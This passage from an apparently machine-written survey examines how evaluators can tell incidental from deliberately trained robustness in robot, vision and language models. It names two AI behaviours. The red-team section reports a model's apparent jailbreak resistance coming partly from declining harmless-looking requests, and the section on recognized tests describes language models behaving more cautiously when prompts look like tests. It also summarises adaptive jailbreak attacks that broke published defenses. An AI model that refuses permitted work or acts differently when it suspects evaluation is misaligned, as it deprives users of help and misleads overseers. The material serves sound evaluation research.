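Pretraining gave the larger average gain, 17 points compared with 11, although nobody had designed it for this benchmark. The two models differ in design and started from different levels, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two methods, but it does show that incidental robustness in robots can be as large as deliberately trained robustness.

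The 58-point gain on camera views probably owes much to the pretraining demonstrations, which came from many laboratories and included several camera views. The model had therefore already seen some variation in view. To separate this effect from a more general benefit of pretraining, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining with demonstrations from a single view, much as others removed drawings from CLIP's training data.

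Neither method improved performance on starting poses much. The pretrained model did slightly worse, though its success rate was already about twice that of the model trained on altered scenes. Most of the difference between the models must therefore come from something other than these two kinds of training.

Camera changes could also hurt a pretrained model on a real robot. After fine-tuning on real demonstrations, Lee and colleagues' model put bread in a toaster in 19 of 20 attempts, both with the usual camera and with one farther to the left. On a task that involved moving liquid with a dropper, the camera change reduced successes from 16 of 20 to zero. The researchers suspect that this task needs precise vision and that the pretraining data contained few tasks like it.

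### New camera views from another source

Fei and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same seven kinds of change, so their results don't show how far its robustness extends. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, partly answered this for camera views by testing the same model on LIBERO tasks with views from a different study.

The trained model's success rate was 88 percent for small changes of view, 66 percent for medium ones and 42 percent for large ones. Its average of 65 percent was below the 93 percent it had scored on LIBERO-Plus, but above the 50 percent of OpenVLA-OFT without the extra training. With the training, success rose from 16 to 72 percent on one group of tasks and from 14 to 49 percent on another, but fell from 90 to 67 percent and from 82 to 72 percent on the other two. Some of these losses may have occurred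 because the trained model had to learn all four groups at once.

Li and colleagues also propose a cheaper remedy. They suspected that a new view distorts the model's visual features but leaves its ability to control the robot intact. To test this, they froze a newer model, π0.5, and learned only two numbers for each of its 2,048 visual features:

new feature = (1 + γ) · old feature + β

The training used one demonstration per task in the new visual conditions. Adjusting only 4,096 parameters raised the success rate under new camera views from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. Adjusting the visual encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, brought it to 90.8 percent.

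This is good evidence that the model had not lost the skills it needed. But it shows that the problem is easy to fix, not that the model generalizes without help, as the paper's title suggests. Someone still has to notice that the camera has moved and record new demonstrations.

### Learning to act without images

Lin and colleagues tried to make a model rely less on images. They cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short segments, described each movement in words, and removed the images. They first trained the model to produce movements from these descriptions and the robot's position, then fine-tuned it with images on three real tasks. For comparison, they pretrained another copy on the same segments with the images included.

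They tested the resulting models with random noise in the camera images. The table gives average success on two tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The last column is success with noise divided by success without it.

| Robot pretraining | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 27.5 | 55 |
| With images | 52.5 | 42.5 | 81 |
| Without images | 90.0 | 67.5 | 75 |
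| Both kinds mixed | 82.5 | 70.0 | 85 |

Pretraining without images raised success under noise from 27.5 to 67.5 percent, but much of this gain came from a general improvement at the tasks. The model pretrained with images kept a slightly larger share of its success when noise was added. The model pretrained without images still did better under noise because its success rate without noise was 90 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the other. With only 40 attempts per model, the differences among the last three shares could easily be due to chance.

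This gain also counts as trained robustness, even though the training included no noisy images. Lin and colleagues removed the images partly to make the model less sensitive to visual changes, and noise is one such change. By contrast, nothing suggests that Lee and colleagues collected their pretraining data to prepare for moved cameras.

### Targeted defenses and the changes they leave out

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a defense against a wider range of problems. They tested models on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance, including errors in the robot's movements, damaged images, reworded instructions and sudden pushes. Their method adds two parts to π0's training.

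The first part uses projected gradient descent, the attack common in adversarial training for images, to find the small error in a demonstrated movement that the model handles worst. The model then trains on both the original and the altered movement. The second part alters the images or instructions and trains the model to produce the same movement as before. An algorithm chooses which alteration i to use at each training step n by picking the highest value of

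recent damage from i + √(log n / times i has been used)

It therefore concentrates on the most harmful alterations but occasionally returns to ones it has rarely tried.

The researchers also trained versions with only one of the two parts, and a simple version that picked image and instruction changes at random. The table shows success rates averaged within each group of disturbances.

| Disturbance | π0 (%) | Random changes (%) | Movement errors only (%) | Input changes only (%) | Full method (%) |
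|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement errors (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Damaged or shifted images (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Reworded instructions (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 |
| Extra objects and lighting (2) | 93.7 | 84.9 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Sudden pushes (1) | 37.1 | 31.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 40.8 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 76.6 |

The full method raised average success by 14 points and lowered it by only half a point when there were no disturbances. Random changes gave no overall benefit because losses on instructions and extra objects offset the gains on damaged images. Varied training can therefore fail if the developer does not balance the variations.

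Sudden pushes are the clearest test of how far this protection extends, because Guo and colleagues say the model did not encounter them in training. Success with pushes rose from 37.1 to 40.8 percent. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness beyond the training, but the gain is small compared with the 27 points on damaged images.

Training on input changes alone improved success under movement errors by 4 points, almost half the gain from the full method. Training on movement errors alone did not help with damaged images on average. It raised success with dead pixels from 21 to 41 percent, but lowered success by 9 points when the image was rotated and by 11 when it was shifted. Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one type of disturbance can benefit others, which is true in some cases but not in general.

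Pushes and movement errors may be difficult for the same reason as new starting poses. These models learn by imitating successful demonstrations, which rarely show how to recover from a mistake. A small error moves the arm to a position no demonstration contains, where the next movement is likely to be worse. The errors build up, and cleaner images do little to correct them.

Adding ordinary demonstrations also made the model more robust. On a real robot, π0 always picked up a bowl in normal conditions. Under disturbances, its success rate was 37.5 percent after 25 demonstrations, 60 percent after 50 and 65 percent after 100. The full method reached 92.5 percent with 25 demonstrations and 95 percent with 100. For disturbances that a developer can anticipate, targeted training was therefore much more efficient than collecting more demonstrations. The real-world test left out sudden pushes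 because they could have damaged the robot.

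## How to tell incidental from trained robustness in an evaluation

Suppose two classifiers each label 80 percent of foggy photographs correctly. One developer trained its classifier on images with artificial fog. The other trained a larger network on varied web images, without aiming for robustness to fog. The scores can't distinguish trained from incidental robustness because they measure only what the finished models do, and the distinction depends on what each model would have done after different training. To find the source of a model's robustness, an evaluator has to know how the developer trained it or compare it with models trained in other ways.

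### Six steps

Each step below rules out one way of misreading a good score.

1. Record what the training targeted, including data augmentation, safety training and any attacks the developer used. Otherwise the evaluator may count trained robustness as incidental.
2. Search the training data for the test condition or, better, remove it and retrain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with LAION-Natural. This rules out the possibility that the model does well only because it has seen such inputs.
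3. Adjust for ordinary accuracy, with one ordinary test for each source of training data if the models learned from different sources. This rules out the possibility that the model is simply better at the task.
4. Hold out whole families of perturbation, such as every kind of noise. This rules out help from a close relative of the test.
5. Test at many levels of severity. This rules out an advantage that exists at only one level.
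6. Increase the attacker's effort and adapt the attack to the model, until more effort finds no more failures. This makes it less likely that the model looks robust only because the attack was weak.

### A two-by-two example

The most informative comparison uses four networks: one with broad pretraining only, one with targeted training only, one with both, and one with neither.

| Training | Accuracy on the targeted perturbation (%) | Accuracy on a held-out perturbation (%) |
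|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Broad pretraining | 60 | 58 |
| Targeted training | 80 | 45 |
| Both | 90 | 75 |

One way to summarize these results is the transfer ratio, which is not a standard measure:

transfer ratio = gain on the held-out perturbation / gain on the targeted perturbation

The ratio is 18/20 = 0.9 for pretraining alone, 5/40 = 0.125 for targeted training alone, and 17/30 ≈ 0.57 for targeted training after pretraining.

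The 0.9 means that pretraining helped almost as much with one perturbation as with the other, which is unsurprising because it was not designed for either. This does not show that the network can handle unfamiliar images, because the pretraining data may have contained both perturbations, or pretraining may have raised accuracy on all images, perturbed or not.

The ratio of 0.125 means that little of the robustness gained from targeted training carried over to the held-out perturbation. A developer who expects only the targeted perturbation should still prefer targeted training, which scored 80 percent on it, compared with 60 percent for pretraining. The ratio also depends on which perturbation the evaluator held out, and one more similar to the targeted perturbation would probably have given a higher ratio.

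After pretraining, more of the benefit of targeted training carried over to the held-out perturbation. Perhaps the pretrained network already had features that help with both perturbations, and targeted training made it use them. But the held-out perturbation may also have been common in the pretraining data, and the 0.57 is consistent with either explanation.

On the held-out test, targeted training added 17 points with pretraining and 5 without it. The difference is the interaction:

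(75 − 58) − (45 − 40) = 12 points

Because of this interaction, nobody can say exactly how much of the total 35-point gain came from pretraining. Pretraining adds 18 points on its own and 30 to a network that also has targeted training.

On the targeted test, targeted training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 6 both without pretraining (from 2:3 to 4:1) and with it (from 3:2 to 9:1). The interaction there is −10 points only because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so it is not evidence that the two kinds of training interfered with each other. On the held-out test, targeted training multiplied the odds by about 1.2 without pretraining and 2.2 with it, so the interaction is positive whether measured in percentage points or in odds.

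With 1,000 separate test images for each network, the 12-point interaction would have a standard error of about 3 points. With 100 images, the standard error would be almost 10 points, and the interaction could easily be due to chance. Results would also vary between training runs, so each row of the table should average several networks. The ratios are even less stable when the gain on the targeted perturbation is small, because that gain is the denominator.

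### Predicting accuracy under a new shift

Evaluators cannot test every shift a model will meet, so it helps to know which measurements predict accuracy on the untested ones. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers from nine pretrained architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets. The best predictor of accuracy on a shifted dataset was accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task. Among measurements that need only the ordinary dataset, accuracy on that dataset was the best predictor.

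Accuracy on artificially corrupted images also correlated strongly with accuracy under natural shifts, but it added little to what ordinary accuracy already predicted. Accuracy under attack added almost nothing. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier will work with a new scanner therefore learns more by testing it on images from several other scanners than by running a corruption benchmark.

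Ordinary and shifted accuracy fell close to a line for only some of the 172 pairs. For others, models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy differed widely under the shift, every model failed, or there was no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues never found that higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy, and they recommended improving ordinary accuracy as the main way to improve robustness.

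Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where higher accuracy on the ordinary test went with lower accuracy on shifted data. They took ten networks that classify tissue slides and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on slides from a new hospital. The effect was small with ordinary training but became obvious when the researchers trained 24 versions at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. An inverse relation can arise when a cue, such as the background, helps on the ordinary test but misleads under the shift.

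When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the ordinary versions with ten passes of retraining, the inverse relation disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues may have missed similar cases because they mostly compared different designs rather than versions of one network. The two results are compatible because ordinary accuracy can be a good guide across a wide range of models but a bad one for choosing among versions of the same model. An evaluator who tests only the version with the highest ordinary accuracy may miss the most robust one. A line fitted across many designs may also give the wrong adjustment for a single design.

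Sometimes an evaluator has images from the new setting but no labels for them. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For one method, which uses how often models agree with each other, the correlation between its ranking of models and their ranking by true accuracy was 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but −0.64 on tissue slides from a new hospital. Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on the corrupted images, but none did on either of two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

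Many of these methods depend on a model's confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong. In one dataset of faces, most people with blond hair were women, and models confidently labeled blond men as not blond. Labeling a few hundred images from the new setting is probably safer than relying on these methods. A random sample of 400 usually estimates accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

### Testing at several severities

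A model can look robust at one noise level and fail at the next. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise at ten increasing levels to MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods intended to improve generalization. The table gives accuracy at three of the levels.

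| Network and training method | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small convolutional network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small convolutional network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

At level 4, CAD leads Mixup by about a point, which is within the variation between runs. Mixup leads by 5 points at level 5 and by almost 11 at level 6. The two ResNet-50 rows are nearly equal at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6. The larger network did better overall, but with ordinary training it still lost 43 points between levels 4 and 6.

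The researchers chose the three best of 20 networks for each method by accuracy at level 4, so some of the later decline may come from choosing networks that happened to do well there, though this is unlikely to explain drops this large. Averaging over severities, as the usual ImageNet-C score does, can hide such drops.

Training on severe changes does not always protect against mild ones. Networks trained on strong noise also handled weaker noise, but those trained on large rotations did not reliably handle small ones. Training on very dark, noisy photographs lowered accuracy on normal photographs. So if an evaluator sees accuracy fall at mild severities and recover at a stronger one, the developer probably trained the network near that stronger level.

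A steep drop in accuracy at the lowest severity suggests that a change was rare in training. Li and colleagues fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features using clean digits. On clean digits, CLIP then did as well as a network trained from scratch, but at the weakest noise level the accuracy of a CLIP ResNet-50 dropped over 40 points more than the other network's. With rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse than the other network at small angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training images contained many rotated objects and very little Gaussian noise, but they did not search the images to check.

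### Attacks adapted to the model

A defense that rounds pixel values can make the gradient zero almost everywhere, which leaves standard gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. The model then looks robust, although images that fool it still exist.

Croce and colleagues describe a defense whose developers reported 52.4 percent robust accuracy. AutoAttack, the standard sequence of four attacks, reduced it to 18.5 percent. The last of the four uses only the model's outputs, yet it found many failures that the gradient-based attacks had missed. That is a warning sign, because an attacker who also has the gradients should do at least as well. When the researchers ran this last attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever its last attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level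 the gradient-based attacks reached.

If a defense rounds its input, the evaluator can adapt the attack by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the defense behaves randomly, the evaluator can average the gradient over many runs. The evaluator can also test the attack by letting it change each pixel by any amount. The attack is faulty if robust accuracy doesn't then fall to zero, since the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else.

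Weak attacks have also made defenses for language models look much better than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

Results on a fixed list of attacks are especially misleading about the source of robustness, because developers can train on published attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that campaigns of 50,000 attempts with disguised requests succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time. Attacks that adapted to the models' replies succeeded far more often, mainly by changing the context of a request rather than its wording. Training on disguised requests could explain the gap, but adaptive attacks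 are also stronger in general. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to run both kinds of attack on a version of the model without that training.

The same study found that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under adaptive attack came from declining to engage at all, so an evaluator should also measure how often a model completes harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

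### Leaked tests and recognized tests

Once researchers publish a test, its items can enter the training data of later models. Shi and colleagues warn that the standard tests of unfamiliar images may also overlap with the data used for large-scale pretraining. Evaluators can check for leaked items by writing new ones in the same way. Suppose a model scores 85 percent on the published items and 70 percent on the new ones, while an older model, trained before the test appeared, scores 60 percent on both. The new items are then probably no harder, and leakage is the likeliest explanation for the newer model's 15-point gap. (These numbers are also invented.)

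Comparing a model's accuracy on old and new sketches can detect leaked items but not domain contamination, since a model that trained on millions of other sketches will do equally well on both.

A language model may also behave more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test, for example because the company in it is obviously fictional. Its score may then overstate how well it behaves in use. New items do not help if they look as artificial as the old ones. The cause may be ordinary trained robustness that has not carried over to realistic prompts, since safety training on artificial prompts could teach a model to be careful mainly with those.

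To check for this error, an evaluator can place the same attacks in realistic material, such as records of ordinary office work, and compare the success rates. If attacks succeed more often there, the original score was too favorable. Equal rates don't rule out the error, because the realistic version may still contain signs of a test that the evaluator overlooked.

### Models with undisclosed training

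An outsider can test a closed model with new perturbations at several severities and with adaptive attacks, but cannot search its training data or retrain it. This makes the extent of the model's robustness much easier to determine than its cause.

The pattern of a model's failures gives some indirect evidence of whether its robustness was trained. If a model resists one kind of attack almost completely and fails against a closely related one, its developer probably trained it against the first kind, though uneven training data could have the same effect. Good results on many unrelated perturbations are harder to interpret, because they could be incidental or the developer could have trained on all of them. A perturbation invented after the model's release is useful because the developer cannot have targeted it specifically, but may still have trained on something similar.

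If robustness to one category of attack rises sharply between successive versions of a model while general ability barely changes, targeted training is a plausible cause. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found that robustness had improved in some respects and worsened in others, which a single overall ranking would not show.

Scoring errors can easily produce a false difference between model versions. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reported attack success rates of 16.8 percent for Llama-3-8B and 40.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B when a rule-based judge scored the replies. A judge that assessed the content of the replies gave 17.2 and 18.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger gap is therefore poor evidence that Meta's safety training had become worse. The same study found that attacks tended to succeed less often against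 larger models. This trend was not statistically significant, but with only seven models, that result is weak evidence for or against an effect of size.

Developers could settle many of these questions by giving evaluators a version of the model saved after pretraining but before robustness training. This version and the final one would supply two of the four rows in the invented example, pretraining alone and pretraining with robustness training. Evaluators could then compute the transfer ratio (0.57 in the example) but not the interaction, which also requires networks without broad pretraining. For a large language model, such networks would be too weak to be a useful comparison.

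### Measuring robustness from gradients

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to rank vision models by robustness without attacking them. The method, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), assumes that a robust model is most sensitive to changes along the visible structure of an image, while a fragile one is sensitive to changes in scattered pixels.

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each pixel, using the model's own answer as the label.
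2. Keep only the signs of the gradient values, sometimes discarding the smallest values, and turn the result into a gray picture.
3. Smooth this picture and the original photograph if necessary, then mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Measure how well the two sets of edges match, and average over about ten photographs.

One of the measures they used for the match is

overlap = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

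where A and B are the sets of marked pixels. If each set has 1,000 pixels and they share 300, the overlap is 0.3.

The evaluation covered 38 models in four groups. SGA matched a 50-step PGD attack on which of two models was more robust in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 74 percent for the best earlier method and 50 percent for guessing. SGA ranked 14 classifiers in 18 seconds, while AutoAttack needed about 5.4 hours for one of them. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values lowered agreement to 62 percent, so their spatial pattern carries information.

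But the test provides little evidence about incidental robustness, because only two of the underlying vision models had not been adversarially trained. Agreement was highest, at about 96 percent, in a group where 12 of the 13 networks came from one series trained with four different perturbation limits. SGA may therefore have mainly detected how strongly each network was trained. For models that answer questions about images, agreement was only 73 percent. The results also depend on the settings. Average agreement would have been 98 percent if the correct ranking had been used to choose settings from 4,608 combinations, but a real evaluator would not have that ranking.

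One model ranked first of seven under the PGD attack but usually fifth under SGA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different properties, and show that agreement rises substantially if the reference ranking also puts this model fifth. This higher agreement does not show which ranking is right. Testing the model with a stronger attack adapted to it would give better evidence, because it might find failures that PGD missed.

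SGA is promising for its intended use, quickly deciding which models to attack first, but it does not replace the attacks. A defense that hides its gradients from an attacker could also distort SGA scores, which are comparable only among similar models. Outsiders cannot use SGA on most closed models because it requires the gradients. Even when it ranks models correctly, its single score for each model cannot show whether the robustness came from targeted training.
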